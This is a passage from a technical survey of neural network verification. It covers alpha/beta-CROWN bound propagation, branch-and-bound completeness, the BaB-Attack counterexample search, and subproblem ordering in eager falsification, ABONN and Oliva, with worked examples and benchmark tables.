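With both slopes at 0, this is lowest at x = 1, which gives a lower bound of −1.1, the same as the crude bound. Raising α₁ to 0.75 cancels the x term and lifts the bound to −0.35, the exact minimum of the linear program.

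α-CROWN makes this adjustment by gradient ascent on the slopes. Every choice of slopes between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the ascent can stop at any time. Xu and colleagues take 100 steps for the original problem and 10 for each later subproblem.

If the limits on the ReLUs are fixed and there are no splits, the best slopes can only match the linear program. But in a deeper network the slopes also affect the limits on later ReLUs, so adjusting them can shrink the triangles, which a linear program has to keep fixed. *Beta-CROWN* includes a test on 200 images with an adversarially trained digit classifier, and none of the methods in this table splits the problem.

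| Method | Verified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation, fixed slopes | 1.0% | 0.1 s |
| Linear program, limits from fixed slopes | 3.5% | 22 s |
| Bound propagation, adjusted slopes | 14.0% | 2.7 s |
| Linear program, limits from adjusted slopes | 14.0% | 40 s |

On this network, better limits mattered more than an exact solution to the linear program.

### What bound propagation loses after a split

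When branch-and-bound fixes a ReLU as on or off, bound propagation replaces it with the identity function or zero, respectively. It then minimises the resulting linear bound over the whole input box, including inputs that would put the ReLU in the other state.

Take b = 0.7, for which the property holds, and suppose the search splits R1 first, which is a poor choice. The "off" part contains only inputs with x ≤ 0. With α₂ = 0, bound propagation gives −0.05 − 0.75x, whose minimum over the whole interval is −0.8, at x = 1, which is outside the subproblem. This bound is worse than the −0.05 obtained before the split.

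If the search then fixes R3 as on, the subproblem requires both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5, so it is empty. Bound propagation still returns a lower bound of −0.8. Once the search fixes R2 as well, nothing is left to split and the bound is still negative, so the search can never prove the property.

Xu and colleagues prove that a branch-and-bound verifier that relies on bound propagation alone is incomplete. Their example is an even smaller network, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0. If one ReLU is on and the other off, the subproblem contains no inputs, but bound propagation still returns a bound of −1.

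### The linear-program check

Xu and colleagues restore completeness by calling a linear-program solver when bound propagation can make no further progress. The linear program includes the split conditions. If these contradict each other, the program has no solution and the verifier can discard the subproblem.

According to their theorem, detecting empty subproblems in this way is enough, but the running example shows that it is not. If b = 0.7, with R1 fixed as on and the other two ReLUs as off, the subproblem contains every x from 0 to 0.5, and f is 0.7 + x there. The true minimum is 0.7, but bound propagation minimises 0.7 + x over the whole input interval and returns −0.3. Because the subproblem is not empty, the emptiness check does not rule it out, and the verifier also needs the minimum value from the linear program. The algorithm in the paper computes that value, so it does not have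 this problem.

The same check can produce a counterexample, as in Planet, because the linear program's solution is a real input once every ReLU is fixed.

To save time, Xu and colleagues' verifier calls the solver only once 12,000 subproblems are open. If the solver proves a subproblem or finds it empty, the verifier tries the larger subproblem it was split from. If that one can also be eliminated, the verifier discards all of its other descendants too.

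### Split multipliers

β-CROWN makes these linear programs unnecessary by adding a term for each split. For "R1 off", which means x ≤ 0, it adds βx, where β is any number that is at least 0. Inside the subproblem βx is never positive, so the sum never exceeds f and its minimum is still a valid lower bound. Outside the subproblem, the term penalises inputs that break the condition.

With b = 0.7, the expression for "R1 off" becomes

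−0.05 + (β − 0.75)x

Setting β = 0.75 raises the lower bound from −0.8 to −0.05, which is also the minimum of the linear program with the condition x ≤ 0. Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed limits, the best slopes and multipliers always give exactly the minimum of the linear program that includes the split conditions.

Multipliers also make it possible to discard the empty subproblem, where R1 is off and R3 is on. Without them, the expression is 2.2 − 3x. A multiplier of 3 on R1's condition adds 3x and gives a bound of 2.2, which is enough to discard the subproblem. A second multiplier γ on R3's condition adds γ(0.5 − x). If the first multiplier rises to 3 + γ, the bound becomes 2.2 + 0.5γ, which can grow without limit because no input satisfies both conditions.

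The verifier adjusts α and β together by gradient ascent, using 20 steps in the experiments. If the ascent stops too early, the verifier may fail to detect that a subproblem is empty and split it further, but it never wrongly declares a property proved. *Beta-CROWN* shows that the search is complete, provided the ascent on β runs to convergence once every ReLU is fixed. In practice, most runs finish or time out before that.

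### Many quick bounds instead of a few exact ones

A verifier can make up for a looser bound by splitting more often, if each bound is fast enough to compute. Xu and colleagues bound 200 to 400 subproblems at a time. *Beta-CROWN* uses batches of 1,024 on the Base, Wide and Deep networks and 4,096 on some others. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the current tool, describes batches of tens of thousands.

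On Base, β-CROWN examined about 208,000 subproblems per property and averaged 118 seconds, or roughly 0.0006 seconds per subproblem, compared with about 0.008 for BaDNB. Wang and colleagues reach this speed by computing the limits on most ReLUs only once, at the start. After a split, they update only the limits of the ReLU they have just fixed. This loosens the bounds but makes the search faster overall on most networks.

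Fast bounds are not enough if they are too loose, as De Palma and colleagues also found. Xu and colleagues tested the two parts of their method separately. With batches but fixed slopes, the method was slightly slower than BaBSR on every group of properties. With adjusted slopes but no batches, it was 2 to 10 times faster, and with both it was 4.5 to 44 times faster.

### Upper bounds in the two algorithms

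Xu and colleagues' algorithm stops with a counterexample when the upper bound of any subproblem falls below 0. They compute this bound by propagation too, swapping the upper and lower lines. Since f never exceeds the bound within the subproblem, the bound can be negative only if every input there is a counterexample.

This is a weak test. In the running example with b = 0.4, f falls from 0.9 to −0.1 between x = 0.5 and x = 1. Any upper bound on f over this interval must be at least 0.9, even though the subproblem contains a counterexample. The algorithm would have to find the counterexample through the linear-program check.

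*Beta-CROWN* suggests getting a better upper bound by running the network at the input where the linear lower bound is lowest, much as BaBSR does. A single counterexample is then enough to make the upper bound negative. As with BaDNB, a looser lower bound can give a more useful input. In the running example with both slopes at 0, the input is x = 1, and the search ends at once. After α₁ has risen to 0.75, the linear function is flat, so it no longer has a single lowest point to try.

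### One instance through α,β-CROWN

The running example with b = 0.4 shows how the stages of the tool fit together:

1. *Attack.* PGD searches for a counterexample. Suppose every run ends at x = 0, so the best upper bound is 0.4.
2. *First lower bound.* α-CROWN raises the lower bound to −0.35, which settles nothing.
3. *Branch-and-bound.* The tool splits R3, as Bunel and colleagues' algorithm did, and finds the counterexample at x = 1 in the "on" part.
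4. *Later attack.* In a harder case, the tool can attack again while branch-and-bound is still running.

With b = 0.7, the same split proves the property.

Xu and colleagues describe the first lower bound and the batched branch-and-bound, but neither attack. Wang and colleagues added the β multipliers. In some experiments, they first ran a 200-step PGD attack, then ran the verifier only on the images that PGD had failed to break.

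The order of the first two stages can change. MathWorks lists a configuration for one benchmark that sets `pgd_order` to "after", so the tool computes a lower bound before it runs PGD. This order makes sense when most properties are easy to prove, since the attack would be wasted on them. The configuration splits inputs instead of ReLUs, in batches of 1,000, and begins with CROWN's fixed slopes. It also sets `enhanced_bound_patience` to 20 and `attack_patience` to 80. Judging by their names, these settings make the tool wait 20 rounds before it switches to α-CROWN and 80 before it attacks again.

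For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also use a mixed-integer solver, according to its developers' description in Ladner and colleagues' report. It computes tight bounds with α-CROWN and passes them to the solver, using the formulation of Tjeng and colleagues.

### Speed-ups on the CIFAR-10 benchmark

Xu and colleagues compared verifiers on the Base, Wide and Deep networks, using one CPU core, one GPU and a one-hour limit per property. They grouped the Base properties by whether BaBSR needed under 800 seconds, 800 to 2,400 seconds, or longer. The third column of the table shows results for an earlier version of the layer-by-layer solver in BaDNB, combined with BaBSR's splitting rule.

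| Properties | BaBSR with linear programs | BaBSR with layer-by-layer solver | Bound propagation with adjusted slopes | Speed-up over linear programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 522 s | 15.7 s | 11.9 s | 44 times |
| Base, medium | 1,335 s | 51.9 s | 42.0 s | 32 times |
| Base, hard | 2,875 s | 628 s | 634 s | 4.5 times |
| Wide | 3,326 s | 511 s | 375 s | 8.9 times |
| Deep | 2,855 s | 230 s | 81.6 s | 35 times |

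BaBSR ran out of time on about half of the properties of the Wide and Deep networks, so the measured difference is smaller than the real one. The gain over the layer-by-layer solver, which also uses a GPU, was much smaller, and there was no gain on the hard properties.

Wang and colleagues used 100 properties for each network, again with a one-hour limit. The next table gives average times and the share of properties left unsettled.

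| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with linear programs | 2,368 s, 36% | 2,871 s, 49% | 2,751 s, 39% |
| Xu et al.'s verifier | 695 s, 17% | 496 s, 9% | 106 s, 1% |
| BaDNB | 309 s, 7% | 166 s, 4% | 10.5 s, 0% |
| β-CROWN with filtered smart branching | 118 s, 3% | 78 s, 2% | 5.7 s, 0% |

By these averages, β-CROWN was 20 to 480 times faster than BaBSR and about twice as fast as BaDNB. However, *Beta-CROWN* takes the other verifiers' times from earlier papers, so the hardware differs. De Palma and colleagues measured much shorter times for BaBSR on six processor cores, which reduce the speed-up to 11 to 140 times.

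The averages also depend heavily on a few unsettled properties. If each counts as a full hour, the three unsettled properties on Base contribute 108 seconds of the 118-second average, and the other 97 averaged about 10 seconds. On a single processor core, β-CROWN left four properties unsettled and averaged about 110 seconds on the rest. The graphics processor therefore made the search roughly ten times faster on the properties it could settle, but only halved the overall average.

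Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the multipliers, using the same code with and without β on adversarially trained networks, with 200 images each and a three-minute limit. Adding β raised verified accuracy from 66.0% to 70.5% on a digit classifier, from 38.5% to 46.5% on one CIFAR-10 network, and from 33.0% to 41.5% on another. Accuracy under PGD was 76.5%, 65.0% and 53.0% respectively, so many images remained undecided even with β.

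Neither paper reports results for violated properties separately. The speed-ups are strong evidence that proofs are faster, but they do not show how much sooner the search finds a counterexample when PGD has failed.

### Later extensions and violated properties

The 2025 and 2026 descriptions of α,β-CROWN list the same main components. Besides the two methods above, they include GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, which add cutting planes (extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation), and GenBaB, which extends splitting to nonlinear functions other than ReLU. The documentation for auto_LiRPA, the tool's bounding library, also lists INVPROP, which uses constraints on the output to tighten bounds. When searching for counterexamples, such a constraint could be f < 0, since the verifier can ignore inputs that cannot satisfy it.

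In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the developers also report a new framework that can greatly reduce the number of subproblems. It cut problem size and total running time by more than 50% on neural Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a controlled system is stable. A smaller search could also reach a counterexample sooner, but total running time does not measure that.

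All of these extensions improve lower bounds or splitting. The developers built a separate search, BaB-Attack, for violated properties where PGD fails to find a counterexample. Zhang's *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks* describes it as part of the α,β-CROWN tool.

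## BaB-Attack: branch-and-bound aimed at finding counterexamples

For some test images, strong attacks find no counterexample, but verifiers fail to prove that none exists. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) call these images hard instances. Their paper, *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, presents BaB-Attack, which searches for counterexamples for such images. BaB-Attack computes lower bounds with α,β-CROWN, but uses them mainly to guess where a counterexample might be.

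### Searching over activation patterns

A gradient attack moves from input to input and can get stuck in a local minimum, such as x = 0 in the running example. BaB-Attack searches over activation patterns instead. Once a pattern is fixed, a linear program finds the exact minimum of f for that pattern. With b = 0.4, the pattern with R1 and R3 on and R2 off gives the counterexample at x = 1, without the search having to cross the hump at 0.5.

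A mixed-integer solver searches the same patterns, and with unlimited time it would be the strongest possible attack. Zhang and colleagues say it is slow in practice because it does not exploit the network's structure, cannot use the near misses that gradient attacks find with little computation, and runs mostly on CPUs instead of GPUs.

### An earlier attack on linear regions

The inputs that share an activation pattern form a linear region. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) searches these regions at random. Its attack looks for the counterexample closest to the original image in straight-line (L2) distance, which is a convex problem within each region. It starts from a counterexample found by a fast attack, draws random points nearby and solves the problem in the region containing each point. With the paper's settings, it checks at most about 1,500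 regions per image.

Walking from each region to its neighbours is impractical because the closest counterexample in a region usually lies where many regions meet, which leaves too many neighbours to check.

Croce and Hein compared their attack with a mixed-integer solver on two small digit classifiers, using 50 images. The attack found the closest counterexample every time, in about two seconds or less on average, while the solver needed more than 1,000 seconds per image. The Carlini-Wagner attack, a standard gradient method, found counterexamples that were on average 3% and 7% farther away than the closest one, and 45% farther in the worst case.

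Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, moved the attack to a GPU and ran it on a network with 2.8 million neurons. Their version stops searching a region once a lower bound shows that it contains no closer counterexample. On one adversarially trained digit classifier, with input changes of L2 norm up to 2, accuracy was 53.6% under PGD with 10,000 restarts and 3.2% under the region attack.

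That classifier is an extreme case because it was trained against changes limited per pixel rather than by L2 length, and gradient attacks that limit L2 length do especially badly on such networks. On a classifier trained against L2 changes, PGD with 10,000 restarts did slightly better than the region attack at L2 lengths of 2 or more.

Random sampling favours large regions, whether or not they are likely to contain a counterexample. BaB-Attack uses lower bounds to choose more selectively.

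### Why verifiers rarely search deeply

Bunel and colleagues' verifiers always split the subproblem with the lowest lower bound. A split usually raises the bound, so the new subproblems tend to have higher bounds than others still open, and the search moves to a different branch. This makes the tree wide but shallow. If a million open subproblems are all at the same depth, they are only 20 splits below the root, while a network can have hundreds of unstable ReLUs.

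This is reasonable for a proof, since the verifier has to eliminate every subproblem anyway. The search needs only one branch to find a counterexample, but it may have to follow that branch deep into the tree before the relaxation becomes accurate.

### Beam search

BaB-Attack goes deeper by keeping only a few subproblems at a time:

1. Choose D ReLUs and create a subproblem for each of the 2^D combinations of their states. In the experiments D is 8, which gives 256 subproblems.
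2. Compute a lower bound for each one, all in a single batch on the graphics processor.
3. Sample K subproblems at random, favouring those with low bounds.
4. Split each of these on D more ReLUs and return to step 2, now with K · 2^D subproblems.

Zhang and colleagues choose K so that each batch fills the processor's memory. If the memory holds 4,096 subproblems, K is 16. After ten rounds the search is 80 splits deep and has computed about 37,000 bounds. A full tree of that depth would have about 10^24 subproblems at its lowest level.

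Let L_i be the lower bound of subproblem i. If L_i is negative, the probability of drawing it first is

p_i = exp(−T · L_i) / Σ_j exp(−T · L_j)

where the sum includes only subproblems with negative bounds. All others have probability 0, since they cannot contain a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues set T to 0.1.

Suppose D is 2 and the four subproblems have these lower bounds:

| Lower bound | exp(−0.1 · L) | Probability of being drawn first | Probability of being among the two drawn |
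|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 20.09 | 69% | 97% |
| −20 | 7.39 | 25% | 83% |
| −5 | 1.65 | 6% | 20% |
| 2 | excluded | 0 | 0 |

The last column assumes K = 2. The search draws subproblems without replacement, so the one with a bound of −5 still has a reasonable chance of being drawn.

The choice depends heavily on the scale of the bounds. If the three negative bounds were −3, −2 and −0.5, the probabilities for the first draw would be 37%, 34% and 29%, which is almost uniform. A larger T would favour the lowest bound more strongly. (Zhang and colleagues call T a temperature, but a temperature normally divides the exponent and has the opposite effect.)

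A low bound may also come from a loose relaxation. Suppose the search splits R1 first in the running example with b = 0.4 and keeps the original limits on R3. Both parts then have a lower bound of −0.35, so the search is equally likely to draw either one, but only the part with R1 on contains counterexamples.

### Smaller mixed-integer problems

BaB-Attack passes some of the selected subproblems to a mixed-integer solver before the beam search has fixed every ReLU. The solver keeps the states fixed so far and searches over the rest. Each problem is much smaller than the original. The time limit is 30 to 360 seconds per problem, depending on the network, and up to eight problems run in parallel on CPU cores.

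### Using near misses

BaB-Attack also keeps a pool of near misses, which are allowed inputs where f is positive but small. The first ones come from a version of PGD designed to produce varied results. Later ones come from the mixed-integer solver and from α,β-CROWN, which runs PGD from inputs it obtains while computing lower bounds. BaB-Attack retains the inputs with the lowest values of f, and no two may have the same activation pattern.

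Diving is based on the assumption that a counterexample will resemble the near misses. It finds the ReLUs that have the same state in at least a given share of the pool and fixes them in that state before calling the mixed-integer solver. It adds these restrictions to those from the beam search.

Local search starts from one near miss and its complete activation pattern. It frees the ReLUs whose states differ across the pool, keeps the others fixed and uses the solver to find the best input. Running PGD again from a near miss didn't help, because PGD or a stronger attack had already optimised it.

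Suppose the pool for the running example contains x = 0.1 and x = 0.6, where f is 0.5 and 0.7. R1 is on and R2 is off at both inputs, but R3 is off at the first and on at the second. Local search from x = 0.1 therefore frees R3. The solver can then search the whole interval from 0 to 1, and it finds the counterexample at x = 1. Gradient descent from x = 0.1 would have ended at x = 0.

The method fails if all the near misses have the same ReLU in the wrong state. With x = −0.1 and x = 0.1 in the pool, the only ReLU in the same state at both points is R3, which is off. Diving and local search would then fix R3 as off, which excludes every counterexample.

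In the experiments, diving fixes a ReLU only if it has the same state in every near miss in the pool. The paper gives a threshold of 0 for local search, which taken literally would free every ReLU, so local search would have to solve the original problem. Presumably the paper means that local search frees a ReLU if its state differs in at least one near miss. In that case, local search fixes the same ReLUs whichever near miss it starts from.

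### What the search gives up

Unlike a verifier, BaB-Attack drops the subproblems it does not sample without proof, and diving excludes further patterns in the same way. So if BaB-Attack finds no counterexample, f* may still be negative.

Beam search could be complete if it backtracked to the subproblems it skipped, but Zhang and colleagues say this often takes too much time and memory, so they focus on finding counterexamples quickly.

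A failed search can still improve the upper bound on f*. Zhang and colleagues compared the lowest margins each attack found on four of the networks, for images where every attack failed. BaB-Attack found noticeably lower margins than AutoAttack and two versions of PGD.

### Results on hard instances

Zhang and colleagues began with all 10,000 test images for each of eight networks. They ran AutoAttack and two strong versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, then tried to verify the remaining images with α,β-CROWN. The hard instances are the correctly classified images that were neither successfully attacked nor verified.

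Two of the networks, which Tjeng and colleagues had also used, had been trained to be easier to verify. They had only one hard instance between them, so the comparison covers the other six networks. BaB-Attack and the mixed-integer solver each had one hour per image. The times are averages over the images on which each method succeeded.

| Network and radius | Proved robust | Broken by earlier attacks | Hard instances | Broken by BaB-Attack | Broken by mixed-integer solver |
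|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, digits, 0.3 | 8,171 | 1,576 | 47 | 20 (36 s) | 20 (66 s) |
| B, digits, 0.3 | 6,746 | 2,271 | 616 | 32 (167 s) | 20 (2,210 s) |
| C, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 4,748 | 1,664 | 151 | 3 (55 s) | 3 (989 s) |
| D, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 4,965 | 1,643 | 265 | 1 (96 s) | 1 (867 s) |
| E, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 4,435 | 2,069 | 914 | 6 (108 s) | 3 (1,852 s) |
| F, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 900 | 4,207 | 1,207 | 26 (66 s) | 9 (938 s) |

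BaB-Attack found counterexamples for 88 of the 3,200 hard instances, compared with 56 for the solver. On average, it was 9 to 18 times faster on every network except A, where start-up accounts for much of the total time. Both methods used eight CPU cores, but BaB-Attack also had a GPU. The solver was otherwise a strong baseline, because Zhang and colleagues gave it tight bounds on each ReLU from α-CROWN.

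They also tried six more attacks that search over inputs. Square Attack, with more queries than AutoAttack normally gives it, broke four images on A and three on B. A more compute-intensive setting of AutoAttack broke two on A, and the Distributional attack broke one each on B and F. The other three, including MI-FGSM, broke none.

The MI-FGSM result is weak evidence against the method. The attack took 20 steps of 2/255, so no pixel could move more than about 0.16 from its starting value, while the radius on the digit networks was 0.3. It ran for about 0.02 seconds, while BaB-Attack's successful runs averaged 36 to 167 seconds, depending on the network. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether PGD or MI-FGSM would have found more if run for as long as BaB-Attack.

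### Which components helped

Zhang and colleagues also tested the components separately on the two digit networks.

| Version | Images broken on A | Images broken on B |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search with random choices | 8 | 4 |
| Beam search guided by lower bounds | 16 | 6 |
| Guided beam search and diving | 16 | 10 |
| Guided beam search and local search | 20 | 31 |
| All components | 20 | 32 |

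Lower bounds helped on A, but local search made by far the largest difference on B. No test used local search without beam search, so we can't tell how many of the 31 images needed the branch-and-bound tree. Differences as small as 4 against 6 could be due to chance, since the search makes random choices.

This comparison lists 20 hard instances for A instead of 47. Both full methods found counterexamples for 20 images on A, so the comparison may include only images already known to have them.

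### How the selection affects the conclusions

AutoAttack has a success rate of zero on the hard instances because Zhang and colleagues removed every image it could break. The results therefore show that BaB-Attack finds some counterexamples that AutoAttack misses, but not how much stronger it is overall. Across the full test set of network B, BaB-Attack's 32 counterexamples lower attacked accuracy from 73.62% to 73.30%. Verified accuracy is 67.46%, so most of the gap between attacked and verified accuracy remains.

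The success rate of 88 in 3,200 is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many of the other 3,112 images have counterexamples. If almost none do, BaB-Attack did very well and the shortcoming is in the verifier, but if many do, both methods missed most of the counterexamples. On A, the smallest of the six networks, at least 43% of the hard instances had counterexamples, compared with at least 2% on the other five. Hidden counterexamples may be rarer on the larger networks, or only harder to find.

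In *Towards Robust Machine Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, Jaeckle (2022) avoids this problem by choosing a separate radius for each image. He searches for the smallest radius at which PGD can still find a counterexample, allowing up to 20,000 restarts. Every case in the resulting benchmark is known to have a counterexample, so a perfect attack would score 100%.

On the Base network, PGD failed to find a counterexample within 100 seconds in 83% of cases. MI-FGSM with random restarts and tuned settings failed in 27%, and an attack guided by a trained neural network failed in 9%. For attackers with full access to the network, these results are much better evidence for momentum than MI-FGSM's zero on Zhang and colleagues' images. But Jaeckle's benchmark has the opposite bias, since it contains only cases that PGD can eventually solve, so it cannot measure how well an attack finds counterexamples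 that PGD would never reach.

A third approach starts with ordinary images and reduces the radius. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) took the first 40 correctly classified images for each of three digit classifiers and used AutoAttack to find a small radius at which each image had a counterexample. A verifier then searched at smaller and smaller radii, for up to 30 minutes at a time. It found a closer counterexample in 53.3% of the 120 cases, with an average reduction in radius of 26.3%. So AutoAttack can miss closer counterexamples even on images not chosen for difficulty.

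### Later searches

Some later methods use activation patterns without a branch-and-bound tree. *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (2024) keeps gradient descent but adds a term based on ReLU states. In its experiments, the method was about as good as PGD on normally trained networks and significantly better on adversarially trained ones.

In *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025), Tong, Zhu and colleagues compare ways of moving between linear regions to find a network's largest output. MILP Walk solves a mixed-integer problem over all the regions that contain the current point. LP Walk, which some of the same researchers developed earlier, solves a linear program in one region and steps just past the solution into the next. Both can get stuck at a local optimum. In the running example with b = 0.4, either would move from x = 0.2 to x =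 0 and stop, because no region touching 0 contains a lower value.

Tong and colleagues' method takes ordinary gradient steps and restarts near the best point when progress slows. It caught up with the other two as the networks grew, and then overtook them, because each step takes much less computation. The networks had random, untrained weights, so the result may not carry over to adversarially trained classifiers. Still, it suggests that solving each region exactly can be a poor use of time on a large network.

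*Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025), which cites BaB-Attack, keeps a verifier's branch-and-bound tree but gives priority to subproblems that seem more likely to contain a counterexample.

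## Choosing which subproblem to examine first

Unlike BaB-Attack, a verifier cannot drop subproblems without proof, but it can choose which to examine first. A good choice can save a lot of time if the property fails. If the property holds, the order hardly matters, because the verifier has to close every subproblem.

### A tree with eight leaves

Suppose three rounds of splitting produce a tree with eight leaves, only one of which contains a counterexample. The tree has 15 subproblems: the original problem, then two, four and eight parts. Suppose also that the relaxation is too loose to reveal the counterexample before the search reaches that leaf. Each split requires bounds for both parts, so the number of bounds depends on the order in which the search examines the subproblems.

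| Order | Fewest bounds | Average | Most bounds | Bounds if the property holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always towards the counterexample | 7 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Breadth-first (one whole level at a time) | 9 | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Depth-first (always the left part first) | 7 | 11 | 15 | 15 |

The amount of work that a good search order can save grows quickly with the depth of the tree. In a full tree with 20 rounds of splitting, going directly to a counterexample requires computing 41 bounds, while searching the whole tree requires more than two million. A good order saves less if many leaves contain counterexamples, since almost any order then finds one early.

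The last column assumes that the verifier chooses each split based only on the current subproblem, so the tree is the same whatever order the subproblems are examined in. Order can still affect a proof indirectly, for instance if the verifier derives a fact in one branch that lets it discard another, as Planet does.

### Eager falsification: ordering the rival classes

*Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wan et al., 2021) treats each incorrect class as a separate subproblem and starts with the one that seems most likely to score higher than the correct class.

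To rank the rivals, they compute an interval of possible scores for each class over the whole box. If the correct class r has scores between l_r and u_r, and a rival s has scores between l_s and u_s, the rival's label affinity is

A(s, r) = u_s − l_r if u_s ≥ l_r, and −∞ otherwise

An affinity of −∞ means the verifier can rule out the rival in advance, as Tjeng and colleagues' solver does. Otherwise, the affinity is the negative of a lower bound on the margin against that rival, so taking the highest affinity first means taking the lowest lower bound first.

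In Guo and colleagues' example, the correct class scores between 1 and 14, and its three rivals score between 4 and 24, −11 and 0, and −4 and 8. The rivals' affinities are 23, −∞ and 7, so the verifier tries the first rival, then the third, and skips the second. The finite affinities are loose bounds on a rival's lead because the rival's highest score and the correct class's lowest may occur at different inputs. Subtracting the linear expressions for the scores before bounding the difference lowers these bounds to 12 for the first rival and 2 for the third, but the order stays the same.

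The ranking can also change with the size of the box. For one image of a 7, Guo and colleagues' method ranks the digit 3 as the most likely wrong answer at a radius of 5, but the digit 9 at a radius of 7 (the radii are apparently on the scale from 0 to 255). At a radius of 3, it rules out every wrong digit, which proves the property.

They checked the ranking on six digit classifiers with 100 images each. Higher-ranked rivals usually had counterexamples more often than lower-ranked ones. On one network at radius 3, however, the fourth-ranked rival had counterexamples more often than the first. They attribute this to loose intervals.

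They then added the method to four verifiers and tested it on eight networks that classify digits, using a 32-core processor and a three-hour limit per run. Their "acceleration" is the time saved divided by the new running time, so 0 means no change and 1 means twice as fast. The largest values they report are 36.63 for MIPVerify (Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier), 4.55 for Neurify and 218 for DeepZ.

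The figure of 218 comes from a convolutional network at radius 5, where the new method saved time by discarding impossible rivals, not by finding counterexamples sooner. DeepZ proved all 100 images robust both with and without the method. Computing the intervals took 10.54 seconds and verification then took 0.22 seconds, compared with 2,362 seconds originally.

Neurify already discards such rivals, so Guo and colleagues credit its gain to the order alone. A gain of about that size is plausible for violated properties. If one rival in nine has a counterexample and each takes equally long to check, Neurify would check five on average in a random order, but only one in a perfect order. However, Neurify gained most on convolutional networks trained for robustness, at small radii, where most properties probably hold, so something other than order may have contributed. Guo and colleagues do not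 give separate times for violated and proved properties.

They also don't mention a gradient attack in any of the four baselines. An attack aimed at each rival class in turn might have found many of the same counterexamples in less time.

### ABONN's score

ABONN, the verifier in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, ranks subproblems made by splitting ReLUs. Let L be a subproblem's lower bound, d the number of splits that led to it and K the number of ReLUs in the network. ABONN runs the network at the relaxation's solution and assigns a score:

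- −∞ if L is above 0, since the subproblem contains no counterexample
- +∞ if the relaxation's solution is a real counterexample, which ends the search
- λ · d/K + (1 − λ) · L/L_min in all other cases

The paper does not define L_min, but it is presumably the lowest bound found so far, which would keep the ratio between 0 and 1. The weight λ is 0.5 by default.

The term with L favours subproblems with low bounds, as BaB-Attack's sampling does. The depth term favours subproblems whose bound is still negative after many splits, because a loose relaxation is then less likely to explain the negative bound.

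In a large network, the depth term has little effect on ABONN's score, so the score ranks subproblems almost entirely by their lower bounds. Suppose L_min is −2.7 and two subproblems of the Wide network, which has 6,244 ReLUs, have lower bounds of −2.0 and −1.9. With λ = 0.5, the subproblem at −1.9 would have to be about 230 splits deeper than the other to get the higher score.

### The selection formula

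ABONN uses Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores promising branches but regularly returns to neglected ones. Despite the name "Monte Carlo", ABONN makes no random choices. It starts at the root and moves down one fork at a time until it reaches a subproblem it has not split. It splits that subproblem, scores both parts and updates each ancestor's score to the higher of its two children's scores.

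At each fork, ABONN takes the child with the larger value of

score + c · √(2 ln N / n)

where n is the number of subproblems created so far in that child's part of the tree, including the child itself, and N is the corresponding number for the parent. The square root is large for a child that the search has rarely visited. The constant c, 0.2 by default, sets how much this counts. With c = 0, the search always follows the higher score.

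Suppose child A has a score of 0.45 and 31 subproblems, while child B has a score of 0.35 and 5 subproblems, so N is 37. The formula gives 0.55 for A and 0.59 for B, so ABONN chooses B despite its lower score. If the scores don't change, ABONN returns to A after two splits under B.

### ABONN's results

ABONN's developers compared it with a breadth-first verifier and with α,β-CROWN on 552 robustness properties, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. They chose properties that were neither very easy nor very hard for the breadth-first verifier. The table shows how many properties each method settled.

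| Network | Properties | Breadth-first | α,β-CROWN | ABONN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers of 256 | 112 | 95 | 96 | 92 |
| Digits, 4 layers of 256 | 104 | 59 | 43 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10, Base | 115 | 27 | 32 | 106 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide | 101 | 26 | 38 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10, Deep | 120 | 23 | 40 | 67 |

ABONN settled far more properties than the breadth-first verifier on the CIFAR-10 networks but slightly fewer on the digit networks. The experiments ran on a machine with eight processor cores, which puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because it relies on large batches on a graphics processor.

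The paper reports inconsistent speed-ups on individual properties. Its abstract gives maximums of 15.2 times on digits and 24.7 times on CIFAR-10, while its results section describes speed-ups of around 1 to 5 times and 20 to 80 times.

Plots for two of the networks separate violated properties from proved ones. On the smaller digit network, ABONN's times for violated properties varied less than the baseline's, and there was almost no difference on proved ones. On Deep, ABONN was clearly faster on violated properties, and the baseline ran for its full 1,000 seconds on many of them.

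Unexpectedly, ABONN was also faster on the proved properties of Deep. Its developers suggest that the new order led to better choices of which ReLUs to split. But in their pseudocode, the splitting rule depends only on the current subproblem, so the tree should be the same whatever order the subproblems are examined in. Either the rule in the code also uses information from earlier in the search, or the two programs differ in some other way.

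### Oliva's greedy and annealing searches

Some of the same researchers built Oliva, which uses ABONN's score but moves through the tree in simpler ways. Zhang and colleagues (not the group behind BaB-Attack) describe two versions. The greedy version always takes the child with the higher score, as ABONN would with c = 0.

The other version borrows from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts many poor choices early on and fewer as a "temperature" falls. At each fork, Oliva computes

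q = exp((lower score − higher score) / T)

With probability q, the search picks one of the two children with equal probability. Otherwise it takes the child with the higher score. The temperature T starts at 1 and falls by 1% before each new descent from the root.

If two children score 0.45 and 0.35, the chance of choosing the lower-scoring one is about 45% at first, 38% after 100 descents and 6.5% after 300. Each descent ends in one split, so in this example a search that finishes within the first hundred splits chooses between the children close to randomly.

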